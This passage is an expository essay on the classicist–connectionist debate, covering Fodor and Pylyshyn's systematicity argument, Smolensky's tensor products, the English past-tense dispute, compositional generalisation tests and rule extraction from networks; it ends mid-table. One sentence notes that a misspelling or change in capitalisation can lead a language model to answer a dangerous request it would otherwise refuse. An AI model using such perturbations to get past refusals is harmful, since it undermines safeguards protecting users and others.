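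A classicist can get exact rules back by giving 00 and 01 different meanings, just as one can write separate rules for coffee in cups and coffee in cans. The syntactic argument therefore refutes the impossibility claim wherever the finer meanings are reasonable, although the simulation reply does not. To save the claim, Horgan and Tienson needed an actual network in which patterns have different effects even though they mean the same thing on the best account of their meaning. In 1992 they still called it an open question whether any connectionist system could have the features their view required.

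## Must a network that thinks be carrying out symbolic rules?

Horgan and Tienson wanted a network with structured representations but no strict rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn, two leading classicists, had already argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that there was little room for such a network. They claimed that a network without structured representations cannot explain how people think, and that a network with them is only a new kind of hardware for a symbol system.

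### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements. A traveller with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals, though they admitted that this was an empirical bet. If an animal can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, it should also be able to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

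Their argument comes to this:

1. Thought is systematic, and this is no accident.
2. Systematicity follows if thoughts consist of reusable parts and mental processes respond to the way the parts are arranged.
3. A network whose representations have no such parts could have one of two related abilities without the other, so it does not explain systematicity.
4. A network whose representations have such parts, and whose processes respond to them, implements a classical symbol system.
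5. Therefore, a network either fails to explain systematic thought or implements a classical symbol system.

In a classical machine, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part. A machine that writes down P whenever "P and Q" appears on its tape can therefore handle every such inference with one operation. A network might instead have one node for "A and B", another for "A", and a connection through which the first excites the second. It makes the same inference, but the node for "A and B" has no parts, and its label only helps the reader. Inferring "A" from "A and B and C" requires a separate connection, so such a network could infer that John went to the store from a premise about two people or four, but not from one about three.

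Spreading each node over many units doesn't help, because a pattern can extend over a thousand units without having any meaningful parts. Finer features don't help either. Suppose a network has one feature for John as the lover and another for John as the beloved. If each feature is indivisible, having the first doesn't give the network the second. Smolensky's answer to McCarthy had relied on features of roughly this kind.

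Fodor and Pylyshyn also objected to the idea that a family of overlapping patterns represents coffee. They used the example of inferring that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If its meanings in the two premises are merely similar, someone has to explain what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion. Smolensky could answer that an approximate match makes the inference reliable rather than certain, but he would then have to explain how reliable it is.

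Either outcome of the dilemma is bad for the connectionist thesis. If the networks it describes are not systematic, the thesis may be true of them but explain little about minds. If they implement a symbol system, rules over symbols describe them exactly, and Smolensky had said that this would defeat his programme.

### Rules that are wired in

The storage claim survives the dilemma, because Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a classical system must explicitly represent the expressions it works on but need not store its rules. A program that analyses sentences must construct a description of each sentence's structure, but its grammar can be built into the wiring. At least some rules must be wired in, because a machine that had to look up a rule before applying any rule would never start.

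In *Issues in Symbol Processing*, Touretzky (1987) gave the example of a thermostat, which follows the rule that the furnace is on if the temperature is below the setting and off otherwise. As with the exclusive-or network, the rule describes the device accurately, although the device does not contain it. Touretzky thought a symbolic theory's rules need only describe a system accurately in this way.

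So showing that a network's knowledge is in its weights is not enough to refute classicism. But according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, good evidence that people store and consult rules would count against connectionism, unless connectionists said that the network was implementing a classical machine.

Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Fodor and Pylyshyn went too far in saying that networks with distributed representations cannot build new structures out of old ones. He had built networks that could. But he had designed them to implement ordinary symbol processing, which Fodor and Pylyshyn readily accepted that networks could do.

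### Tensor products

Smolensky responded by attacking premise 4. He looked for a network that has structured representations without implementing a symbolic program. An implementation might run faster and survive hardware faults, he wrote, but it would be "just as brittle" as the original program. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) sets out the method he developed in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

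The problem is order. Let the letter A be the vector (1, 2) and B the vector (3, 1). If a network represents a string by adding up its letters, AB and BA both come out as (4, 3). Smolensky's solution is to give each position a vector too. The letters are called fillers and the positions roles. A tensor product representation binds each filler f to its role r and adds up the results:

> vector for the structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

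The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Two filler numbers and two role numbers give four products, so the network needs four units, which we can arrange in a square. The upper and lower rows correspond to the filler's first and second numbers, and the left and right columns correspond to the role's first and second numbers.

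| Role vectors (first; second) | String | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0); (0, 1) | AB | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0); (0, 1) | BA | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0); (0.6, 0.8) | AB | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0); (0.6, 0.8) | BA | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

AB and BA now differ. One recovers, or "unbinds", the letter in a position by multiplying the left activation in each row by the first number of an unbinding vector and the right activation by the second, then adding the products. Because the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each can serve as its own unbinding vector. Unbinding the first letter of AB with (1, 0) gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 in the upper row and 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 in the lower row. The result is (1, 2), which is A.

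This case is easy because each position has its own column of units. In the other two lines of the table, the roles overlap and the left column mixes both letters. For instance, the upper left unit of AB has an activation of 2.8, with 1 from A and 1.8 from B. Unbinding with the first role itself gives (2.8, 2.6), which is A plus 0.6 times B and is closer to B than to A.

A better unbinding vector gives 1 when multiplied with its own role and 0 when multiplied with the other. For the first position that vector is (1, −0.75), since 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. Applying it to AB gives 2.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 1 and 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2, which recovers A exactly. The vector for the second position is (0, 1.25), which recovers B by giving 2.4 × 1.25 = 3 and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

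Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is always possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two role units allow only two independent vectors, so this network cannot always recover a three-letter string exactly. He saw an advantage in this, because a tensor product network can store longer structures with gradually increasing error, whereas a computer with seven registers stores seven items perfectly and has no room for an eighth.

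To represent a phrase inside a phrase, the network binds the whole pattern of the inner phrase to another role. Each level of nesting multiplies the number of units needed. With 100 units for fillers and 100 for roles, one binding takes 10,000 units, and binding the result to another such role takes a million. Smolensky also showed that nearly all earlier ways of representing structures in networks were special cases of his method. NETtalk, for example, has a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions, which amounts to giving each role a unit of its own.

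The method explains why a network that can represent "John loves the girl" can also represent "the girl loves John". A network with vectors for "John", "the girl", "lover" and "beloved" can represent either sentence, and it uses the same vector for "John" in both.

### Parts that are nowhere in the network

A representation with parts explains little unless the network's processes respond to the parts. In the example with overlapping roles, a second layer of units can reverse any string if each row follows these equations:

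> new left = 0.6 × left + 0.8 × right
> new right = 0.8 × left − 0.6 × right

The upper row of AB changes from 2.8 and 2.4 to 3.6 and 0.8, and the lower row changes from 2.6 and 0.8 to 2.2 and 1.6, which gives BA. The same weights reverse every pair of letters because they swap the two roles and leave the fillers unchanged, and the network does this without extracting any letter.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that processing of this kind cannot explain systematicity. On their definition, one expression is a classical part of another only if it is present whenever the other is. For example, anyone who writes "A and B" also writes "A". But when the network represents AB, no unit has the activation of 1 that A contributes or the 1.8 that B contributes. A unit has only their sum, 2.8, which countless other pairs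 of numbers also produce. The letters exist only in the analyst's calculation, so they cannot cause anything in the network.

In his reply, Smolensky agreed that only the activations and weights cause what the network does, but he held that the symbolic parts still help explain it. He argued that the vectors and weights have matching structures, and that it follows mathematically that the network computes a certain function over symbols. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, denied that symbol structures with no causal role could explain how thoughts combine.

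Smolensky seems to be right about explanation. If we replace A with another letter in the first position, only the second position of the reversed string changes, and we can use the equations to explain why. That seems enough for a part to matter. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed a symbol to be scattered through a computer's memory, and even a whole expression to take up less space than one of its parts. They required a mapping from expressions to physical states that combines the parts in the same way at every level, and the tensor product does this.

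This success brings back the other side of the dilemma for Smolensky. If tensor products count as genuine symbol structures, the reversing network looks like an implementation. "Swap the two letters" describes what it does completely and without exception, so the exactness claim is false of this network. Smolensky replied that networks for harder tasks work differently. A network that interprets a sentence, he wrote, should have a symbolic description of its input but should process it by satisfying many soft constraints at once rather than by applying rules to the sentence's structure. Rules would then describe the processing only approximately. On this view premise 4 is false, because a network can respond to the parts of a representation without responding exactly as a symbolic program would. In 1990 he had a general theory of the representations but not of the processing.

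Philosophers divided along similar lines. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, used Smolensky's work to argue that networks can have systematic representations without implementing a classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* held that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute its conclusion.

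### Can be systematic, or must be?

The two sides also disagreed about what needed explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn had foreseen that connectionists could choose to build only systematic networks. They replied that this would merely stipulate systematicity, and that a theory has to supply a mechanism that makes minds systematic. Fodor and McLaughlin developed this objection by treating systematicity as a law of psychology. They argued that if a theory only allows minds to be systematic, it leaves it a coincidence that all of them are.

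Tensor products do not supply that mechanism. The layer that reverses strings has 16 possible weights, from each of four units to each of four others. It works because the lower row has the same four weights as the upper row and the other eight weights are zero. If one of the lower row's weights changed, the network would still reverse strings of letters whose second number is 0 but would garble AB and BA. It would then have the kind of gap that people don't have, but it would be just as much a tensor product network.

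Classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either. Fodor and Pylyshyn derived the systematicity of English from the assumption that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, which can appear on either side of "loves". But a grammar could instead have separate lists of subjects and objects, with "John" only on the first. This grammar would be just as classical, yet it would produce "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a classical theory would need special provisions to allow this. Perhaps it would, but a classical system need not use the simpler grammar. Both sides therefore need something else, such as evolution or learning, to explain why real minds are systematic.

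This may be why the exchange went on for so long. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* listed several networks offered as answers to the challenge and reported that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print. By then some critics denied that thought is systematic at all, and *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) was still defending the systematicity of thought against them.

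### Jumping twice

If learning makes minds systematic, researchers can train a network and see how it handles rearrangements. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known test of this kind in 2018. They used about 20,000 commands in a tiny artificial language, each paired with a sequence of actions, so that "walk twice" means WALK WALK. The networks read each command word by word and produced the actions one at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best networks got over 99% of the rest right.

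They then left every longer command containing "jump" out of the training data. The training data still included "jump" by itself, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations. The best score on commands such as "jump twice" was only about 1%. When the test commands required more actions than any in training, the best score was about 20%. A person who can jump and knows what "twice" means can jump twice without being taught to, so the networks look very like the phrase book.

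But when Lake and Baroni instead left combinations with "turn left" out of training, the networks got about 90% of them right. Turning left still occurred in training as part of other commands, such as "walk left", whereas jumping occurred only in response to the bare command "jump". The networks could generalise to new combinations, but not by applying a principle that covered all verbs.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni kept the basic kind of processing but changed the training. They trained a transformer, the network design behind current language models, by meta-learning, in which a network practises on a long series of small tasks to get better at learning new ones. Each task gave the invented words new meanings, so memorising earlier meanings did not help. The network had to interpret new combinations of words after seeing a few examples. On a similar task with made-up words and coloured circles,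 people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. Another version of the network made almost no errors on the "jump" test but still failed when the answers had to be longer than those in training.

Meta-learning may be the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. A network that treats each combination separately does badly in this training, so the weights move towards a solution that reuses its parts. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, argued in 2025 that incentives and practice of this kind matter more than the network's design. New designs trained from scratch can fail to generalise systematically even when their training data are perfectly systematic.

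Language models do much better. They can write a poem in Shakespeare's style that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training text. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Griffiths and colleagues suggest a link with meta-learning, because predicting the next word in very varied text trains a model to learn new tasks from a few examples.

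A misspelling or a change in capital letters can still lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or fail on rare combinations. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that a gap between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before". The gap is also harder to measure than it used to be, because people make some of the same mistakes. For example, both people and language models are more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable.

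These models do not settle where human systematicity comes from. They learn from trillions of words written by people who were already systematic, while a human learner needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. Language models trained on amounts closer to that have a much less impressive command of language.

### From behaviour to rules

A network that fails a test of generalisation may still be following a rule. People who know the grammar lose track of sentences such as "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", as would a classical program with too little memory. Failures on long sequences are therefore weak evidence against rules. The failure on "jump twice" is much better evidence, because the sequence is short and the same networks could handle "walk twice". They had not learned a rule for "twice" that applied to every action.

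Success is harder to interpret. Many of the networks that seemed systematic in the early 1990s had been trained on every word in every position, so their tests required little generalisation. A network that succeeds with new combinations probably does have representations with reusable parts, as premise 2 would suggest, but this doesn't show that it carries out symbolic rules. The reversing network has reusable parts, and it swaps letters by computing four weighted sums.

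If people interpreted the made-up words by applying the rules, as a classicist would expect, they should have given the systematic answer nearly every time. But they got about a fifth of the answers wrong, often in regular ways, such as translating the words one by one from left to right. Griffiths and colleagues take results like this to mean that a network trained on symbolic tasks describes how people think more precisely than a purely symbolic model does. The network's match with people in the 2023 study is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included typical human errors in its training. A classicist can also attribute people's errors to performance rather than competence.

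Two systems can give the same answers, and even make the same errors, by different steps, as the two exclusive-or networks did. Researchers therefore have to examine and alter a network's activations to find out whether its steps follow the arrangement of symbols. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) did this and found that tensor products closely approximate vectors inside several language models.

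## Is the English past tense a rule or a pattern of weights?

The best-known dispute over whether a network's orderly output comes from a rule is about English verbs. Most form the past tense with "-ed", but about 180 do not. Young children often get common irregular verbs right at first, then start to say "goed" or "comed", and later return to "went" and "came". Children who learn an invented verb such as "rick" tend to use "ricked" as its past tense. They can't have copied "ricked" or "goed" from adults, so psychologists took these forms as evidence that children had acquired a rule.

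Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a network that made the same kind of mistakes as children learning the past tense. They argued against the view that speakers store rules as statements that the language system can read but the speaker cannot put into words.

### Verbs as sets of sound triples

The network turns the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense. It has 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden units. Every input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights.

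A set of active units has no order, so Rumelhart and McClelland represented the order of sounds in a word by cutting it into overlapping triples. With # for a word boundary and A for the long vowel, "came" becomes #kA, kAm and Am#. One unit for each possible triple would have required about two billion weights, so they described the sounds by features such as "vowel" or "made at the back of the mouth". Each unit stands for a triple of features. One, for example, detects a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, so it comes on for both "came" and "bid". Smolensky's "roundedness" feature, mentioned earlier, is a triple of this kind. The encoding program also switched on units for many slightly wrong triples, so that whatever the network learned about one verb would spread to verbs that sounded similar.

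An output unit adds up the weights from the active input units and turns on with a probability that rises with the total, as in harmony theory. All the weights start at zero. During training, the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the program adds 1 to its weight from every active input unit and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, the program does the reverse.

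### From "came" to "comed" and back

Rumelhart and McClelland explained the childlike errors with a smaller network of eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern has one active unit from units 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so (2, 5, 8) becomes (2, 5, 7). The one exception, (1, 4, 7), stays the same.

They first trained this network on one regular pattern and the exception, 20 times each, until it got each output unit right almost 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 possible patterns. Seventeen of these pushed the weights towards swapping, and after ten passes the network swapped the exception as well. The weights began to accommodate the exception only when the network made very few errors on the regular patterns. After 500 passes, it nearly always got everything right.

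The verbs followed a similar schedule:

| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | 10 passes alone, then 190 with the next group |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | 190 passes |
| 86 of low frequency | 72 | 14 | None, used only for testing |

During the first ten passes, the network learned regular and irregular verbs equally well. After Rumelhart and McClelland added the 410 new verbs, forms such as "comed" and "camed" became stronger than the correct irregular forms and stayed stronger until about the thirtieth pass. The correct forms then slowly recovered. Errors like "goed" were more common than errors like "wented" at first, but the gap closed with training, and older children also make relatively more errors like "wented". Rumelhart and McClelland measured how well the network's output supported each of a few candidates, such as "came",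 "come", "comed" and "camed", rather than letting it choose freely among all possible words.

For the 86 unseen verbs, though, the network had a much freer choice of responses. It got over 90% of the output features right overall, and almost 85% for the irregular verbs. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was among the responses that exceeded a set strength. The network also produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling".

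### Lawful behaviour

Rumelhart and McClelland compared the network to a honeycomb. The cells have a regular shape because balls of wax press against each other, and a rule can describe that shape although nothing in the process states the rule. In the same way, the network handles "walk" and "go" with one procedure and one set of weights, without first classifying the verb as regular or irregular. They thought it slightly wrong to call the network either one large rule or a collection of memorised pairs, because similar verbs blend together in the weights.

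This supports the storage claim for the verb network. Rumelhart and McClelland also had some evidence for the exactness claim, from their earlier work on how people recognise printed words. People see a letter more accurately in a string that follows English spelling, such as SLET, than in a random string. But SLNT, which breaks the spelling rules, helps them just as much, and it had the same effect in an earlier network that Rumelhart and McClelland had built. The spelling rules therefore describe people's letter perception only approximately. Whether the same is true of the past tense depends on how well the verb network matches people.

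### What the coding leaves out

The linguist Alan Prince and the psychologist Steven Pinker thought the match was poor. Their 1988 paper *On Language and Connectionism* examined the model's assumptions and results in unusual detail.

Pinker and Prince first criticised the network's coding of words as triples of sounds. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight). Both break into #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, where # marks the edge of a word, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although English speakers have often swapped neighbouring sounds in this way, as when "brid" became "bird". The coding also makes reversing a word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easy to learn as leaving it unchanged, although no known language marks anything by reversing words.

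Another objection concerned the three pronunciations of "-ed", as in "walked", "jogged" and "patted". Adjectives such as "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed" have the same three endings, and the plural "-s" varies in a parallel way in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses". Linguists can explain all of this with one ending for each category and two general rules about which consonants can stand together. A network that learns only past tenses learns the pattern only for verbs, and a separate network would have to learn it again for plurals. Pinker and Prince argued that the pattern's frequent repetition in English would then be a coincidence.

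These are good objections to the triples, though the first two would apply equally to a symbolic program that used triples. The point about plurals is more fundamental because it concerns the decision to learn the past tense in isolation.

### "Membled" and "toureder"

Pinker and Prince found that the network gave either no strong response or at least one strong wrong response for 24 of the 72 unseen regular verbs. It gave no strong response for "jump", "pump" and four others. It produced "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "typeded" for "type". The count is a little harsh, since the correct form also passed the threshold for 12 of these verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children gave the regular form for invented verbs only 51% of the time in one well-known experiment. But adults do not hesitate over the past tense of "jump", and the network had by then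 been trained on each of 336 regular verbs at least 190 times.

Pinker and Prince traced the network's failures to its lack of a variable, a symbol that stands for any stem whatever its sound. The rule "add -ed to the stem" applies to every new verb in the same way. The network links the ending to particular sounds, so a verb that shares too few of them with the training verbs may get no ending. If they were right, the past-tense rule describes the network only approximately but describes adult speakers very well. The claim that rules describe this knowledge only approximately would then be true of the model but false, or at least unsupported, for the people the model was meant to explain.

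### The training diet

The proportion of regular verbs in the training data jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when the network began to make childlike errors. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended this schedule by assuming that children learn the most common verbs first and then acquire many new ones rapidly. Pinker and Prince checked the assumption against records of four children's speech. About half of each child's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors started. The parents' speech matched the schedule even less, because they used irregular verbs several times as often as regular ones.

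Nearly all English nouns, including the common ones, have regular plurals, so no child goes through a period in which irregular plurals dominate. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times, starting at the age of two, before he first said "foots" at nearly four. A change in the proportion of regular words can't explain why the error came after the correct form.

They also doubted the network-based explanation that "ated" is a blend of "ate" and "eated". Children also say "wenting", which suggests that they sometimes mistake an irregular past tense for the stem and add an ending to it. In an experiment by Stan Kuczaj, errors like "ated" almost vanished when children first heard the right stem in a phrase with "will". This is stronger evidence than a general resemblance between learning curves, because the two explanations predict different results.

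### Verbs that sound alike

"Ring" and "wring" sound identical, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". A network that receives only sounds must give both verbs the same past tense. The problem extends to verbs made from nouns. A general "ringed" a city with artillery, and a baseball player "flied out" rather than "flew out". Pinker and Prince explained that irregularity belongs to a verb's root, and that a verb made from a noun takes the regular ending because it has no verbal root.

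Adding information about meaning to the network's input would not be enough, because "hit", "strike" and "slap" have similar meanings but form their past tenses in three different ways, while "stand" and "understand" differ in meaning but follow the same pattern. Pinker and Prince concluded that the system must represent which word it is processing, separately from the word's sound and meaning. The objection is decisive against this network, but it is less clearly an objection to weights, since a symbolic rule based only on sounds would also fail on "ring" and "wring".

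### A rule and a memory

Pinker and Prince proposed that speakers produce regular forms with a rule and remember the irregular ones. A remembered form blocks the rule, so an adult who can recall "went" does not say "goed". Irregular verbs tend to be frequent or to come in families such as "blow", "grow", "know" and "throw". This fits the proposal, because frequency and family resemblance both help people memorise words. Regular verbs need neither, because the rule produces their past tense. Networks are good at learning such loose families, and Pinker later argued that the memory for irregular verbs is associative and works rather like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, which would make both sides right about part of the vocabulary.

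Pinker and Prince also showed that errors like "goed" are no evidence against rules. They sketched a program that forms candidate rules from the verbs it meets, strengthens a candidate each time a verb fits it, and lets the candidates compete. Suppose the rule behind "spoke" has a strength of 1 and matches three quarters of the features of "speak", for a score of 0.75. The "-ed" rule matches only a fifth of them. At a strength of 2 it scores 0.4 and loses, but when more regular verbs have raised its strength to 4 it scores 0.8, and the program produces "speaked". It makes the same mistake as the network, for much the same reason, while using explicit rules. (Pinker and Prince offered it only as an illustration, and left it to other mechanisms to find the one truly general rule.)

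### Approximate rules and exact ones

Smolensky assigned rules mainly to conscious thought and expected them to describe intuition only roughly. Pinker and Prince replied that nobody teaches children how to pronounce "-ed", and that speakers follow principles they have never heard of. In the 1920s, Americans began to say "broadcasted" and "joy-rided", treating these as verbs made from nouns, even though guardians of correct usage explicitly told them to use the irregular forms "broadcast" and "joy-rode".

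They also denied that a rule must be either stored in a network or merely a convenient approximation. If a network like the one for verbs has a weight of 1 from each input unit to the matching output unit, weights of 0 everywhere else, and suitable thresholds, it copies its input. "Leave the word unchanged" describes its behavior exactly, though no part of the network reads an instruction. The storage claim is therefore true of this network, as it is of Touretzky's thermostat, but in both cases the exactness claim is false.

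To tell whether a more complicated network implements a rule, Pinker and Prince suggested asking why it has its structure. The rule is a by-product if the structure follows from simple facts about units and learning, but the network implements the rule if the structure makes sense only in light of it. They noted that the slightly wrong triples in the verb network always had the middle feature right, a choice that reflects what linguists know about sounds and that nothing about units would suggest. The test works well for parts that a designer put in. It is harder to apply to weights learned in training, because examples of a rule may lead a simple learning procedure to the same weights that a linguist would have chosen.

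In a letter about the controversy, Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that such networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense. They wanted to know what people learn and how. Prince and Pinker (1988) wrote that September that a network design flexible enough to learn anything explains nothing unless one appeals to the rules it happens to implement.

### Later networks

McClelland and Patterson later argued that if the regular past tense comes from a rule that applies to any stem, children should acquire it suddenly, and a verb's sound and meaning should not affect how people use it. They reported that children acquire it gradually and that both sound and meaning matter. This evidence counts against a rule that works alone and appears all at once, but less against the program that produced "speaked", in which rules gain strength gradually and compete. Looking back after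 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who had won, but thought that the model had turned research on language towards the statistics of what learners hear.

In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a recurrent network on the past tense. It reads a stem one sound at a time and produces the past tense in the same way, so it doesn't need to represent words as triples of sounds. It learned almost all its training verbs, regular and irregular, and was nearly always right on new regular verbs, where the 1986 network had made errors such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". The following year, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater compared the recurrent network's past tenses for invented verbs with people's. The agreement varied from one trained copy of the network to another, and even the combined results of many copies matched people's answers less well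 than the results of an older program that learned weighted rules.

### "Friquish" and "cormasive"

The past tense is a poor test in one respect, because every theory predicts "-ed" for most new verbs. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied a less regular part of English, the use of "-ness" or "-ity" to turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" and those in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "assertiveness" and "sensitivity".

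The researchers made up 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and measured which noun the language model GPT-J preferred for each. They then fitted two much simpler programs to GPT-J's training text. One learned weighted rules, like the program that had beaten the recurrent network on invented verbs. The other stored examples and chose the ending that similar adjectives take. Both programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular groups, but the program that stored examples did much better for adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous".

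GPT-J was also sensitive to how often individual words occurred in its training text, even in the regular groups. Rules that cover a whole group give no reason to expect this. The researchers concluded that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy. People seemed to use analogy too, but they appeared to count each known word once, as if from a mental dictionary, whereas every occurrence of a word in the training text affected GPT-J.

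This is better evidence than the past tense provided, because the two programs made different predictions and one of them failed. But it tests only one way of learning rules, on one pair of endings, with a 2021 model that is small by current standards. A supporter of rules could add narrower ones until they fit the variable adjectives, but eventually the list of rules would be hard to distinguish from a list of examples, which would support the compactness claim.

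The result also doesn't show what GPT-J stores. The successful program looks adjectives up in a list, and nobody supposes that GPT-J does the same just because its choices match. Similarly, a network's output can fit a rule without showing that the network stores that rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's network, a program with competing rules and a child can all produce "goed". Touretzky thought that the success of networks like Rumelhart and McClelland's proved only that such tasks do not require symbol processing. Behaviour cannot settle how the knowledge is stored, although it can rule out particular rules, as "wrung" rules out any rule that considers only sound.

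## Could rules be extracted from the networks of the 1980s and 1990s?

A network's outputs do not reveal how it stores what it knows, so researchers also examined the insides of trained networks, and some tried to write down what they found as rules. For small networks, the results were much better than some had expected. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, for example, quotes a remark by Michael Mozer and Smolensky that all one sees inside a network is "a big pile of goo".

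### What the hidden units stood for

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a network that learns the relationships within two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve members and a family tree of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "father", the network has to produce the person who completes the fact, in this case James. Each person has a separate input unit, so the input doesn't indicate which people share a generation or nationality. The network has to learn its own encoding of people in a small group of hidden units.

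In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network on facts from family trees and inspected the weights from the inputs for 24 people to six hidden units. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third the branch of the family. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network completed the other four correctly.

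Features like these allow something close to a rule. Hinton described a unit that comes on if the first person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, and then activates "old" in the answer. He called this a micro-inference. Each one settles only one property of the answer, so it takes several together to pick out a person, much as with Smolensky's soft constraints. Hinton also noted that units with in-between activations do not divide people cleanly into two sets, so "if the person is old" is an idealisation. The task was also easy to interpret, since anyone drawing the two family trees would use nationality, generation and branch.

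The reading network NETtalk was harder to interpret. It takes a letter with three neighbours on either side and outputs the sound of the middle letter. Few of its 80 hidden units had an obvious label, so Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg looked at patterns of activation across all of them. They listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" in "cat" and "c" in "city", and averaged the hidden activations over all the occurrences of each pairing. A clustering program then repeatedly joined the two most similar averages until all 79 formed one tree. The tree's main division was between vowels and consonants, a split found in all the trained copies of the network. The vowel pairings were grouped mostly by letter, and the consonant pairings more by sound.

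Here "vowel" and "consonant" name regions of activation space, as "mine" and "rock" did in Churchland's example. But averaging removes the differences between one "c" and the next, and according to Smolensky, such differences make rules over concepts inexact. Also, a clustering program produces a tree from any data, whether or not the network uses the groups.

Berkeley and colleagues came closer to finding a rule in 1995. They trained a network on 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", to report each argument's type and whether it was valid. Its ten hidden units were value units, an unusual kind that activates only when its total input is close to a particular value. After training, they presented all the arguments again and plotted each hidden unit's activations as dots along a line. The dots often bunched into bands. For each band, the researchers looked for what the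 arguments in it had in common, which could be an input that never varied or a pair of inputs that always matched or always differed.

In hidden unit 8, the arguments fell into three bands of 192 each, with an average activation of 0.03 for arguments with "or", 0.11 for "if … then" and 0.82 for "not both … and". Other units divided the arguments less neatly. In hidden unit 3, 456 of them fell into a band near zero and had nothing in common. Yet every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units, and the properties of those bands together nearly matched the textbook rule for this inference, modus ponens. The only missing condition was that the conclusion must be negated if and only if B is, which the network did not need because its training arguments were so restricted.

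Berkeley thought this made a preliminary case that networks are symbolic systems, but *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* called that conclusion premature. The bands do count against the idea that a single unit must represent something finer than any ordinary concept, since "or" is an ordinary concept. The rule is weaker evidence, because it matches the textbook only for the kinds of argument in the training set and because the method was designed for value units, which most networks don't have.

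### Counting conditions

A more ambitious programme was to turn a whole network into a list of rules. The basic difficulty is that even a single unit can take several rules to describe. Suppose a unit has three on-or-off inputs, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −3. It comes on if its total input is above zero. With one input on, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and with two on, it is 4 − 3 = 1, so the unit comes on exactly when at least two of its inputs are on. Describing this with plain rules of the form "if all of these are on" takes three rules, one for each pair of inputs. The single rule "if 2 of these 3 are on" can replace them. Rules that count inputs in this way are called M-of-N rules.

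The saving grows quickly. A rule for "at least 10 of 20 inputs are on" still takes one line in M-of-N form. The plain list needs 184,756 rules, one for each choice of ten inputs out of twenty, because when exactly those ten are on, no other rule on the list applies.

| When the output is on | Plain "if all of these" rules | M-of-N form |
|---|---|---|
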